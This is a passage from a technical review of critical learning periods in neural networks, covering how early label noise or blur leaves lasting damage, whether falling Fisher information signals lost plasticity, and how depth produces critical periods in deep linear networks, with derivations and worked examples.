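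The milder effect of redrawn labels makes sense if memorization causes the damage, because a network can't memorize a label that keeps changing. Fresh noise can even help. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) describes networks that fit their training images perfectly but generalized badly. Further training with a random 20% of labels flipped raised their test accuracy to within about one percentage point of normal training.

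Igl and colleagues then trained a network for 700 epochs with a fixed share of correct labels, followed by 800 epochs with only correct labels. Between the phases, they froze the network and trained a new last layer on correct labels to measure how useful the existing features were. The final network performed markedly worse when the features gave around 60% accuracy in this test, but suffered little when they gave only about 30%.

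They call these half-useful features "legacy features". Gradient descent reuses them because they already reduce the loss, and adds others to make up for their weaknesses instead of replacing them. As this account predicts, the final networks relied on more features in the harmful middle range. Networks that started with nearly useless features recovered, which also counts against inactive units as the main cause, since those networks would have had the most memorizing to do. The account also fits the earlier finding that noise images did less harm than blurred ones.

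Igl and colleagues trained a new network to copy a damaged network's answers on the training images, without access to the true labels. The new network reached normal test accuracy, so the damage was in the old network's internal features rather than in its answers to those images.

The legacy-feature account does not explain why the unregularized network of Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas lost almost 29 points after training on fully random labels. Their first phase was harsher than that of Igl and colleagues, because the network had to memorize conflicting labels for altered copies of the same image, and the harm grew with the number of copies. Igl and colleagues also used weight decay and momentum throughout. Nobody has tested both versions in the same setup, so it is unclear which difference matters.

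Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, confirmed that partial noise does lasting harm in several architectures. They trained networks for 100 epochs with noisy labels and for another 100 with correct ones. As the noise in the first phase rose from zero to 50%, final test accuracy fell steadily:

| Dataset and network | No noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected network | 98% | 97% |
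| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100, small vision transformer | 51% | 40% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG16 | 43% | 30% |

A new network trained for only 100 epochs on correct labels reached about 84% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on Tiny ImageNet, so the gap isn't due to the noisy networks having fewer epochs of correct labels than the networks in the first column. The networks in both columns trained for 200 epochs, so overtraining doesn't explain the gap either. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2024) warns about overtraining as a source of confusion in experiments of this type.

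A shorter noisy phase would probably do less damage. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a two-layer convolutional network mathematically and finds that it first fits the correctly labelled examples, learning features that generalize, and only later memorizes the wrong labels. If larger networks behave the same way, switching to correct labels before memorization begins would leave the network with mostly good features. Igl's experiments used hundreds of epochs of noise and Lee's used 100, which is ample time for memorization.

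Training on fully random labels has no such useful first stage. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) studied networks with most of their weights removed. Training them first on random labels for up to ten epochs gave no advantage over an untrained start, and training on random labels for longer began to reduce accuracy.

### The role of the training settings

Permuted labels did no harm in the one setup where researchers tested them. Fully random labels do severe harm when networks train with plain gradient descent, but almost none when they train with data augmentation, weight decay and momentum, as most image classifiers do. Partly wrong labels are the most likely to cause problems in practice, because they reduced accuracy even in networks trained with weight decay.

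However, that weight decay was very weak. The pull towards zero at each step (learning rate times decay constant) was 0.00000015 for Igl and colleagues. For Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, it was 0.00005 during their first 150 epochs on correct labels, which is more than 300 times as strong. A network trained with the weaker pull keeps its old features for far longer.

Lee and colleagues tested stronger remedies, but only on networks whose first training phase used a tenth of the images, with 50% label noise. Augmentation raised these networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70% to 84%, while a new network with augmentation reached 92%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 12% to 23%, compared with 46% for a new network. The small image set accounts for part of the remaining gap. None of these studies applied the full treatment that erased the effect of random labels, including its high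 learning rate, to networks damaged by partial label noise alone. The harm from noisy labels may therefore also be largely avoidable.

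## Fisher information and the fall in plasticity

Final accuracy shows that an early deficit has done harm, but not what has changed inside the network. Hubel and Wiesel could record from the cortex to see which cells still responded to the deprived eye. Unlike the cortex, which rewires itself, an artificial network keeps the same connections throughout training, but how strongly its output depends on each one changes.

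Achille and colleagues measured this dependence with Fisher information. It rose early in training and then fell, and networks were most sensitive to blur around the epochs when it was highest. They took the fall as a sign that the network was losing its ability to reorganize, and used it to explain the critical period.

### From a small weight change to a matrix

Suppose a network with weights w gives label y the probability p_w(y|x) for an image x. If the weights change by a small amount δ, the probabilities change slightly too. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, gives the size of this change:

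KL = E[log p_w(y|x) − log p_{w+δ}(y|x)]

Here E is the average over labels drawn with the network's original probabilities. Let g be the gradient of log p_w(y|x) with respect to the weights, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. For small δ,

log p_{w+δ}(y|x) ≈ log p_w(y|x) + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

The probabilities of all labels add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Differentiating that sum once gives E[g] = 0, so the term δᵀg averages to nothing. Differentiating it again gives E[H] = −E[ggᵀ]. This leaves

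KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = E[ggᵀ]

Averaging F over the training images as well gives the Fisher information matrix. Achille and colleagues omit the factor of one half, which does not affect any trend.

For a network with 1.6 million weights, F has about 2.6 trillion entries. They therefore computed only its trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal, which equals the average squared length of g:

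tr(F) = E_x E_{y∼p_w} ‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖²

To estimate the trace of the Fisher information matrix, the researchers passed a training image through the network, drew a label at random according to the network's own probabilities, and computed the squared length of the gradient for that label. They then averaged over many images and draws. Using the correct labels instead would measure the ordinary training gradients, whose size and spread showed no clear trend during training and no relation to the sensitivity to blur.

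The trace of the Fisher information describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current weights, so it can be noisy where the loss is irregular. For this reason, most of the measurements come from residual networks (ResNets), whose loss is fairly smooth. The measurements for other networks use an estimate based on how much random noise each weight tolerates before the loss rises.

### An example with one weight

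A network with a single weight w and two possible labels, 1 and 0, is small enough to work out by hand. Let the input be x = 1 and the probability of label 1 be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

The gradient of the log probability is 1 − p for label 1, which the network draws with probability p, and −p for label 0, which it draws with probability 1 − p. The Fisher information is the average square:

F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

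At w = 0 the network gives both outcomes equal probability (p = 0.5), and F = 0.25. At w = 4 it gives one outcome nearly all the probability (p ≈ 0.982), and F ≈ 0.018. Starting at w = 0, raising w by 0.1 moves p from 0.500 to 0.525, but starting at w = 4, the same change moves p only from 0.982 to 0.984.

Fisher information has fallen by a factor of 14 only because the network has become more confident. The network can still respond to new data. If the correct label turns out to be 0, the gradient of the loss equals p, so the confident network's first correcting step is about twice as large as the undecided network's, although its prediction has to change more. A fall in Fisher information during training might therefore reflect growing confidence and have little to do with plasticity.

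### Measurements during training

In a ResNet trained on sharp images throughout, the trace rose steeply during the first epochs. It began to fall once test accuracy levelled off, though accuracy still improved slightly while the trace fell. An approximation of the full matrix's determinant, which also accounts for how weights act together, showed the same pattern. Achille and colleagues call the rise a memorization phase and the fall a forgetting phase, in which the network discards variation in the images that does not help it classify them.

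They then compared this curve with the sensitivity curves from sliding windows of blur, 40 and 60 epochs long. The sensitivity S_k(t) followed the trace F(t) closely after they fitted the relation

F(t) = a·exp(c·S_k(t)) + b

with a, b and c free to vary. The trace comes from a single moment in the training of an undamaged network, while the sensitivity comes from the final test error of a damaged one, so nothing in the arithmetic forces them to agree.

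However, a fit with three adjustable constants can match almost any two curves that rise and fall together. The constants cannot shift a peak in time, so the meaningful finding is that the two peaks occur at the same time. Both peaks occur while the network is improving fastest, and other quantities that change quickly in this phase might match the sensitivity equally well.

In a network that started on blurred images, the trace also grew larger and stayed well above normal after the blur ended. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network had to memorize labels image by image and so needed more information for the same task.

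Measuring each layer's share of the total Fisher information gives the most detailed picture of the damage. The undamaged nine-layer network relied mostly on layers 3 to 5, which process image features of intermediate size. When the images stayed blurred until epoch 100, layers 6 and 7 dominated, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped long after the images became sharp. When the blur ended earlier, layer 6 quickly lost part of its share and the middle layers gained. Turning the images upside down, which does no lasting harm, left the shares unchanged.

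They call this ability to redistribute Fisher information among the layers information plasticity. They argue that a network has it during the early rise and loses it during the fall. The network can therefore move its processing to the layers best suited to sharp images if the deficit ends early enough. After that, the distribution is fixed, and the network can only adjust within it.

The layers' shares of Fisher information indicate where the output is most sensitive to the weights, but not what those weights encode. A layer can therefore have lasting damage even if its share hardly changes. The lowest layers' shares hardly changed under blur, yet the first-layer filters of the damaged networks were smooth and stayed smooth.

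### Crossing a bottleneck

Fisher information also approximates the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. If the weights are a position in a landscape and the loss is the height there, high Fisher information corresponds to a narrow ravine and low Fisher information to a broad valley. Achille and colleagues propose that training first takes the network through narrow ravines, where it learns useful features, and then into a broad valley. If the data change after that, they suggest, the network is trapped in a valley that suits the old data.

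This picture connects the timing of the critical period with the measured rise and fall in Fisher information, but it has two gaps. One is that the loss landscape changes when sharp images replace blurred ones, so a valley for blurred images may be a steep slope for sharp ones. The curvature on the old data therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to leave the valley.

Low Fisher information is also an odd sign of rigidity, because it means that the weights can move without much effect on the output. Elastic weight consolidation, a method for preventing forgetting, treats weights with low Fisher information as free to learn something new. To explain why a network gets trapped in a valley of the loss landscape, the account needs a barrier around the valley, and the trace of the Fisher information at the bottom does not measure one.

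Networks damaged by blur finished training in more sharply curved regions. Achille and colleagues suggest that this curvature may be a by-product of the damage, since the early phase had already largely determined the networks' performance.

### Does growing confidence explain the fall?

The one-weight example extends to real networks. For a network with two categories and an output score f(x), the trace is

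tr(F) = E_x[p(1 − p) · ‖∇_w f(x)‖²]

Here p(1 − p) is a confidence factor, as in the example, and ‖∇_w f(x)‖² is a gradient factor that measures how strongly the score depends on the weights. A loss of plasticity should lower the gradient factor. If only the confidence factor falls, the network's predictions have merely become more confident.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, separated the effect of confidence from the rest of the curvature in a network that learned to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The largest curvature in any direction fell late in training, but the same measurement without the confidence factor kept rising to the end. Once a network classifies most images correctly, it can reduce the loss further just by scaling up the last layer's weights, which pushes the probabilities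 towards 0 and 1 and so shrinks the confidence factor. Squared error has no confidence factor, so this mechanism did not lower the curvature when the network was trained with that loss.

The research group behind the blur study also made a similar measurement. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) report that the gradient factor stayed roughly constant during training while Fisher information rose and fell. The two papers differ on whether the gradient factor grows or stays level, but neither shows it falling.

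The confidence factor might even contribute to the early rise. With two categories, it is largest at the start, when both are equally likely, so it can only fall. With ten, it can rise first. When a network narrows ten equally likely answers down to two, the Fisher information for the difference between those two scores increases fivefold. It falls towards zero only when the network becomes confident in one of them.

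Confidence explains the layer-wise results less well than it explains the rise and fall of the total Fisher information. For any image, the confidence factor multiplies every layer's contribution by the same amount, so it largely cancels when each contribution is divided by the total. The shift from the middle layers to the upper ones is therefore better evidence of a lasting internal change than the rise and fall of the total.

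*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* provides a further test, because its networks train with squared error and still show critical periods. The corresponding Fisher information treats the output as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width. In the simplest case, D equal weights multiply to give a single number m, and the trace is

tr(F) = D · m^(2 − 2/D)

If m starts near zero and training raises it to a positive target, this quantity never falls. A fall in Fisher information therefore does not seem necessary for a critical period, at least in networks of this kind.

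### When high Fisher information goes with better accuracy

If Fisher information caused the damage, it should have the same relation to accuracy whatever raises or lowers it. Golatkar and colleagues found the opposite relation to the one in the blur study. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with regularization switched on or off at different epochs, and all of them reached 100% training accuracy. Networks in which the trace of the Fisher information peaked higher tended to have higher test accuracy, with a correlation of 0.92. The trace at the end of training had a correlation of only 0.29 with test accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

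They conclude that early curvature matters more than the curvature where training ends. Weight decay raised the peak of the Fisher information trace and improved accuracy, but in the blur study the damaged networks had the higher trace. They suggest that both too little and too much curvature may be harmful.

Changes in the trace could also come simply from changes in the size of the weights. These networks used batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard range, so the network's answers don't depend on the overall size of the weights feeding into the normalization. If all those weights halve, the answers stay the same, but the gradients double and the trace quadruples. Weight decay shrinks weights, so it can raise the trace without changing what the network computes.

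Golatkar and colleagues also divided the learning rate by the squared size of the weights. The average of this ratio over the first 100 epochs predicted test accuracy better than peak Fisher information did, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.92. Both predictors go up when the weights shrink, so the correlation between peak Fisher information and test accuracy may largely reflect weight size.

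The same difficulty affects any comparison of curvature between networks. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) notes that ordinary curvature measures depend on how a network's weights are scaled, and uses versions that adjust for weight size. The layer shares in the blur study are not adjusted this way, and that network used batch normalization, so changes in weight size could explain some of the shift between layers.

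### Penalizing Fisher information directly

Correlations cannot show whether Fisher information itself matters. In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (2020), Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues point out that earlier studies had linked early curvature to final generalization without testing the link directly. They tested it by adding a penalty on Fisher information to the loss.

Networks can generalize poorly because the learning rate is too small. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a learning rate of 0.001 produced a steep early rise in the trace of the Fisher information matrix and severe overfitting, while a rate of 0.0316 did not. Across learning rates on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a high trace in the first two to seven epochs was associated with low final test accuracy.

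Cohen and colleagues help explain why small steps have this effect. When gradient descent uses the whole training set for every step, the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, because steps start to overshoot beyond that point. The limit is about 63 for a learning rate of 0.0316 and 2,000 for a rate of 0.001. Training with small random batches does not follow this rule exactly, but larger steps still keep it in less curved regions.

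The penalty of Jastrzębski and colleagues adds to the loss the squared length of the average gradient over a batch, with labels drawn from the network's own probabilities. It restored the accuracy lost to a small learning rate and often added more:

| Network and dataset | Best learning rate | Small learning rate | Small learning rate with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 54.7% | 52.6% | 56.7% |
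| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 45.9% | 36.9% | 49.9% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 76.9% | 71.3% | 79.7% |

The effect of the penalty also depended on when it began. They started it at different points between epoch 1 and epoch 128, and late starts left final accuracy clearly lower and did not close the gap. A short delay sometimes helped. In a separate experiment, they trained two networks for 20 epochs, one with strong regularization and one with weak, then continued training from each with weak regularization and eight different random seeds. The runs that began with a low trace ended in flatter regions, so the first 20 epochs had a lasting effect on the curvature.

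The penalty's effect is the best evidence that something connected with early Fisher information affects the outcome, but besides lowering the trace, the penalty slows learning, especially of wrongly labelled images. When a quarter of the CIFAR-100 labels were random, the penalty raised VGG11's test accuracy from 41.7% to 60.2%. A similar penalty that drew its labels uniformly at random, rather than from the network's probabilities, worked about as well in most comparisons. The benefit may therefore come from slower memorization, which would also lower the trace.

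Memorization would also explain the conflicting correlations. Networks trained with very small steps or on blurred images have a high trace and generalize poorly, possibly because they memorize more. Weight decay can raise the trace by shrinking the weights, without extra memorization. But Jastrzębski and colleagues did not test a temporary deficit, so it is unknown whether holding the trace down during a blurred phase would prevent the damage.

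The trace may still help in timing changes to training. In *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Liu and Gurevych (2024) first trained only the top of a network, then unfroze the lower parts block by block. On DomainNet, a collection of images in different styles, this improved accuracy on unfamiliar styles by up to 2.7 percentage points, as long as the lower parts weren't frozen for too long. They found that the way Fisher information changes early in training helps in choosing when to end the intervention, though it may not directly predict accuracy on unfamiliar data.

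A measure unrelated to curvature can serve a similar purpose. Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, tracked how far the list of all weights had turned from its starting direction:

d = 1 − (w₀ · w_t) / (‖w₀‖ ‖w_t‖)

They placed the end of the critical period where d stops growing quickly. Reducing data augmentation or the amount of training data after that point cut training time by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy. Their critical period is the phase in which augmentation and the full training set still help, so it may not coincide with the sensitive phase for blur. Still, Fisher information is evidently not the only quantity that marks the end of an early phase.

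### The number of curved directions

Research on networks that train on long sequences of tasks has shifted its focus from the total curvature to how the curvature is distributed across directions. The trace is the sum of the curvature in all directions, so a trace of 10 could come from one direction with a curvature of 10 or from a hundred directions with a curvature of 0.1 each. Networks with these two distributions would learn very differently.

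Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, show why with a simplified network whose output depends linearly on its trainable weights. Along a direction with curvature λ, the error after K steps is

error after K steps = (1 − ηλ)^K × initial error

With a learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 steps remove practically all the error along a direction with λ = 1, but only about a tenth of the error along one with λ = 0.01. If most of the error on a new task lies in nearly flat directions, the network cannot remove it in the time available.

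They observed such a collapse in ordinary networks trained on Continual ImageNet, a long sequence of tasks that each involve telling two categories apart. By the 1,400th task, only a few directions still had noticeable curvature at the start of a task. Networks with fewer such directions also reached lower test accuracy. A regularizer designed to prevent the collapse preserved plasticity in all four test settings. However, it works by limiting the size of the weights and keeping the network's features varied, so the benefit may not come from the curvature itself.

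In an earlier study, *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023), Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues compared this explanation with several rivals. They estimated the number of curved directions from a version of the Fisher matrix that uses the correct labels. When they repeatedly reshuffled the labels on a set of images, some networks lost plasticity while their weight updates grew larger, and others kept it while their features became less varied, so neither shrinking updates nor less varied features could explain every case. The number of curved directions fell whenever networks lost plasticity, but the researchers could not explain why it fell.

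Other work associates lost plasticity with too much curvature. *FIRE* (2026) describes rising sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, as one of the main causes of the loss. *FIRE* refers to curvature on the new data, so its claim does not necessarily contradict the bottleneck account, in which low curvature marks the end of plasticity. High sharpness is also compatible with a loss of curved directions. One very sharply curved direction requires a lower learning rate, and the smaller steps then make even less progress along the flat directions. A network can therefore have too much curvature in a few directions and too little in most others, and the trace can either rise or fall.

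The effect of confidence on curvature depends on the type of output. An image classifier's loss becomes flatter as the classifier grows more certain. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies systems that sample actions from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. As these systems grow more certain, σ shrinks and the largest curvature increases in proportion to 1/σ².

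These findings support the general idea that the shape of the loss can limit later learning, but they concern a different failure from the one in the blur experiments. Lewandowski and colleagues measured error on the data the network was currently training on, and Prakash and colleagues also define success as reaching a low training loss. A shortage of curved directions explains why a network cannot fit new data, but not why a network that fits its sharp training images perfectly would still misclassify new images.

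## How depth produces critical periods in linear networks

In the blur experiments, deeper networks suffered more lasting damage, but they were also wider and had more weights. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* separates depth from these factors by studying networks simple enough to describe with a few equations. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto removed the nonlinearities, such as the rule that replaces negative values with zero, leaving linear networks, in which each layer only computes weighted sums of its inputs.

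Stacking linear layers does not let a network compute anything new. Multiplying by several matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by their product, just as multiplying a number by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying it by 6. If linear networks of different depths respond differently to an early deficit, the cause must therefore be how they learn, not what they can represent. Linear networks also lack some faults that might explain critical periods in ordinary networks. For example, their units cannot get stuck at zero, as happened in some of the networks that Maennel and colleagues trained on random labels.

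Learning in a deep linear network is still complicated because the weights of different layers multiply each other, so each layer's weights change slowly while those of the other layers are small. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) that this produces long plateaus followed by rapid improvement, much as in nonlinear networks, and that the pattern changes with depth. Their exact solution to the learning equations requires uncorrelated inputs with equal variance and starting weights aligned with the task, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) explains.

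### Two pathways that share one error

Kleinman and colleagues took their first model from Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*. The same input x passes through two separate stacks of D layers, a and b, and the network adds their outputs:

y = (W_a^D ⋯ W_a^1 + W_b^D ⋯ W_b^1) x

The task is to learn which of 15 properties belong to each of eight items. All eight items share one property. Two properties belong to four items each, four belong to two items each, and every item has one property of its own.

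Singular value decomposition splits such a table into independent patterns, or features, and gives each a strength, called its singular value. In this table, the strongest feature is what all the items have in common, with a singular value of about 3.9. The contrast between the two groups of four has a value of 2.6, the two contrasts between pairs have values of 1.7 each, and the four contrasts within pairs have values of 1 each.

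With suitable starting weights, the network learns each feature independently of the others. Let s be the strength of a feature in the data, and let k_a and k_b be the amounts of it that the two pathways supply. The remaining error is s − k_a − k_b. If the weights are balanced, each of the D layers in pathway a multiplies the feature by the same factor w, so k_a = w^D. For small steps, gradient descent then gives

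dw/dt = w^(D−1) (s − k_a − k_b)

and, since dk_a/dt = D w^(D−1) dw/dt,

dk_a/dt = D k_a^(2−2/D) (s − k_a − k_b)

The equation for b is the same, with k_b^(2−2/D) in front of the bracket. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) derived this growth law for deep linear networks with a single pathway.

The bracketed term is the error, which both pathways share, so any error that one pathway removes is no longer there for the other to learn from. The factor in front depends only on the network's depth and the pathway's own strength. At depth 1 it is always 1, so a weak pathway grows as fast as a strong one. At depth 2 it is 2k, so a pathway that is ten times stronger grows ten times faster. At depth 3 it is 3k^(4/3), so the same pathway grows about 22 times faster.

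### A worked example

The numbers in this example are calculated from the equations, not taken from experiments. A feature has strength s = 10, and both pathways start at 0.01, the starting strength that Kleinman and colleagues used in their main simulations. Pathway b is blocked and stays at 0.01 while a grows to 1. Both pathways then learn until no error is left.

Dividing one growth equation by the other removes the error:

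dk_a/dk_b = (k_a / k_b)^(2−2/D)

Integrating this gives a quantity that stays constant after the block ends. That quantity and the condition k_a + k_b = 10 together determine the final split.

| Depth | Constant quantity | Its value | Final k_a | Final k_b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k_a − k_b | 0.99 | 5.50 | 4.51 | 1.2 : 1 |
| 2 | k_a / k_b | 100 | 9.90 | 0.099 | 100 : 1 |
| 3 | k_b^(−1/3) − k_a^(−1/3) | 3.64 | 9.99 | 0.014 | 690 : 1 |

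Without the block, the two pathways would each end at 5 at any depth. With it, the shallow network keeps a's early lead of 0.99 without increasing it. The depth-2 network preserves the ratio between the pathways instead of the difference, so a grows from 1 to 9.9 while b grows from 0.01 to 0.1. At depth 3, a is growing more than 460 times as fast as b when the block ends, and it removes nearly all the error before b has grown by half.

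In the example, the block lasts until a reaches a set value, which takes longer in deeper networks because they start more slowly. At depth 3, a takes about three and a half times as long to reach 1 as at depth 1. If every block lasts only as long as the shallow network's, the effect of depth is smaller but still large, with final ratios of about 1.2, 8 and 33 to 1.

Once the network has learned the feature, the error and the updates to both pathways are zero, so blocking b changes nothing. A block in the middle of learning can only affect what the network has not yet learned. For example, if both pathways have reached 4 when the block on b begins, and it lasts until a has removed the remaining error of 2, the final split is 6 to 4 at any depth.

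In this model, the critical period for a feature ends when the network has finished learning it, without any separate loss of plasticity. The factor D k^(2−2/D) also gave the Fisher information of a simple linear network in the previous section. It is largest at the end of training, when a block does no harm, so sensitivity to a block does not follow Fisher information here.

Kleinman and colleagues list vanishing gradients among the problems that linear networks avoid. They are right that no nonlinearity cuts the gradients off, but the blocked pathway still falls behind because its gradients are small, and they are small because its weights are small. A linear network therefore doesn't rule out every explanation based on weak gradients.

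### Early, middle and late blocks

Kleinman and colleagues first solved the equations numerically for a feature of strength 10, with 100 random starting points at each of several depths from 2 to 13. They blocked pathway b either for the first 15 epochs or for epochs 100 to 115. The early block shifted the feature towards pathway a, more so in deeper networks. After the late block, neither pathway dominated on average.

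They then trained an actual network on the items and properties. Each pathway had four layers of 100 units, and the learning rate stayed at 0.01. Every block lasted 150 epochs:

| Block on pathway b | Result |
|---|---|
| Epochs 0 to 150 | Pathway a learned all eight features |
| Epochs 400 to 550 | Pathway a learned the four weakest features, and the pathways shared the other four equally |
| Epochs 750 to 900 | The pathways shared all eight features equally |

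The middle block had this effect because the network learns strong features first. By epoch 400 it had learned what the items have in common and how the groups and pairs differ, but not what distinguishes the two items in a pair. The network followed the equations closely before, during and after the blocks. The blocks had a fixed length and the learning rate was constant, so neither a longer deficit nor a falling learning rate can explain why early and late blocks had different effects.

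Nonlinear networks gave similar results. In one with ReLU activations, the middle block also slightly affected features the network had already partly learned.

Even an extremely short early block can matter if the two pathways start out identical. In simulations where all the weights began at 0.005, blocking b for the first five epochs gave a lasting advantage to a, while blocking it for 10,000 epochs late in training had a negligible effect. By the equations, five epochs change each weight in a depth-4 pathway by only about one part in 80,000, yet the final ratio is about 17 to 1. In a network with random starting weights, chance differences between the pathways would be far larger than this five-epoch change.

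The result for late blocks depends partly on how Kleinman and colleagues modelled them. They froze pathway b's weights but let its output keep contributing to the answer, so a only had to learn what was still missing. Closing an eye, by contrast, removes its signal. If a late block removed b's output in the depth-3 example, the error would jump from 0 to 5 and a would grow again, reaching 10 if the block lasted long enough. Both pathways would shrink once b's output returned, and the equations give final values of about 6.5 for a and 3.5 for b. A late block that removes b's output therefore leaves a lasting change, though a much smaller one than an early block does.

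Kleinman and colleagues also tested whether the blocked pathway loses its ability to learn. They blocked pathway b for the first 200 epochs and permanently disabled the second-strongest feature in pathway a, following the design of an animal experiment that Guillery published in 1972. After the block, b learned only the disabled feature. It could still learn, but only where a had left some error.

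In all these simulations, the whole network learned the correct input-output map, because the two pathways' contributions always add up to s, however unevenly they are split. A test of overall accuracy would therefore not reveal the damage, which would show only if pathway b were tested alone. In the depth-3 example, b supplies just 0.14% of the feature. Most tests of a kitten's deprived eye similarly isolate that eye by covering the good one.

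### Uneven pathways without a deficit

Deep networks can also divide features unevenly between pathways even when neither pathway is blocked. Shi and colleagues trained two-pathway networks with 1,000 units per layer from random weights. At depth 2 the pathways shared the features roughly evenly, but by depth 7 each of the strongest features was concentrated in one pathway, and which one depended on the initial weights.

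The growth law also explains this. If a starts at 0.011 and b at 0.010, the final split for a feature of strength 10 is practically even at depth 1, 5.2 to 4.8 at depth 2, and 6.7 to 3.3 at depth 3. Either a temporary block or random weights can create an early lead. Shi and colleagues found that the random differences vanish in infinitely wide networks, which then share every feature evenly. A block would still create a lead in such a network, so width alone should not prevent the effect.

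The equations assume very small steps, however, and larger steps can reverse the outcome. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, proved that a solution with a feature in only one pathway has higher curvature than one that spreads it out. With H pathways, sharing the feature equally multiplies the curvature by

H^(2/D − 1)

For two pathways of depth 3, this factor is about 0.79. At depth 2 it is 1, so sharing makes no difference there.

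Gradient descent cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. In the worked example at depth 3, the curvature is about 65 when the feature is in one pathway and 51 when it is split evenly. Learning rates between roughly 0.031 and 0.039 would therefore make the one-sided solution unstable while leaving the even one stable. This range is narrow, and Kleinman and colleagues used rates well below it, 0.001 and 0.01, for a feature of this strength.

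Kim and Lee observed this in simulations with two pathways of depth 20. One pathway took over the feature first, as the small-step equations predict. Training then began to oscillate, and the oscillations gradually moved part of the feature into the other pathway. A three-layer nonlinear network with two pathways behaved the same way.

Their networks became uneven because of slightly different starting weights, not a temporary block. But in this model, the only effect that remains when a block ends is a difference in strength between the pathways, so a large learning rate should reduce that difference too. The uneven split is therefore permanent only if the learning rate is small enough. Lowering the learning rate before the network has rebalanced would preserve the split.

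### Filling in a table from a few entries

Because the two-pathway network always learns the correct map, it can't explain why early blur lowers test accuracy. To study this effect, Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table from a few known entries. A film service faces this problem when it predicts ratings for films its customers haven't seen. The known entries are the training data, and the error on the hidden entries measures generalization.

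The hidden entries can be anything unless the table has some regularity. Researchers usually assume that it has low rank, meaning that a few features are enough to build it. For example, a table of film ratings might depend mostly on how much each viewer likes action, romance and a few other elements, and on how much of each a film contains.

The network represents a 100-by-100 table as a product of D matrices, W = W_D ⋯ W_1. At depth 1, every entry is a separate weight, so training changes only the known entries and leaves the hidden ones at their random starting values. The network therefore can't generalize. At greater depth, all the entries depend on shared weights.

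Nothing in a deeper network limits the number of features, but the growth law favours a few. From a small start, strong features grow quickly while weak ones stay close to zero, and training stops once the strong ones fit the known entries. Arora and colleagues found that this tendency towards low rank increases with depth. The errors of networks trained from scratch on rank-5 tables show how much it helps:

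| Known entries (of 10,000) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.864 | 0.320 | 0.118 |
| 2,000 | 0.795 | 0.053 | 0.0001 |

These figures are average squared errors over the whole table. The depth-1 errors are close to the share of entries the network never sees (85% and 80%). With 2,000 known entries, the depth-3 network fills in the rest almost perfectly.

In the main experiment, Kleinman and colleagues first trained networks on a table of rank 10, then for another 30,000 epochs on a different table of rank 5. Both phases used 2,000 known entries in the same positions and a constant learning rate of 0.2. At depth 1, the first phase did no harm because the networks did not generalize even without it. At depths 2 and 3, a longer first phase led to a larger error on the second table, and the effect was stronger at depth 3.

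The singular values of the depth-3 network show why later switches led to errors. When the switch came within roughly the first 10,000 epochs, the network had learned few features of the first table, and it went on to find a low-rank solution for the second. After a later switch, it kept extra features to the end of training, which helped it fit the known entries but made it fill in the hidden ones wrongly.

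The loss depends only on the known entries, so gradient descent stops updating the weights once the network fits those entries, even if the fit uses more than five features. A network that starts from small weights reaches a five-feature solution first, while one that starts with ten features can adjust them to fit the new entries.

With 4,000 known entries, the harm disappeared, and the depth-3 network ended with exactly five features whether the first phase was short or long. A rough count suggests why. An n × n table of rank r has r(2n − r) free numbers, which for n = 100 is 975 at rank 5 and 1,900 at rank 10. Ten features therefore provide almost enough free numbers to match any 2,000 entries, but far too few to match any 4,000.

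Kleinman and colleagues also tried a simpler change, training first on a rank-6 table and then on the same table with one feature removed. A depth-2 network trained on all or half of the entries dropped the extra feature, as the equations predicted. With 1,500 known entries, it converged to a different solution and never reached the lowest possible rank.

An early solution thus persists when there are too few later data to rule it out. This is close to the legacy-feature account of Igl and colleagues, but the linear model adds a testable condition for recovery, namely enough data in the second phase.

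Networks with smaller starting weights could train longer in the first phase without harm, presumably because they took longer to learn the unwanted features. But when the first phase was long enough to do damage, they ended up worse than networks with larger starting weights.

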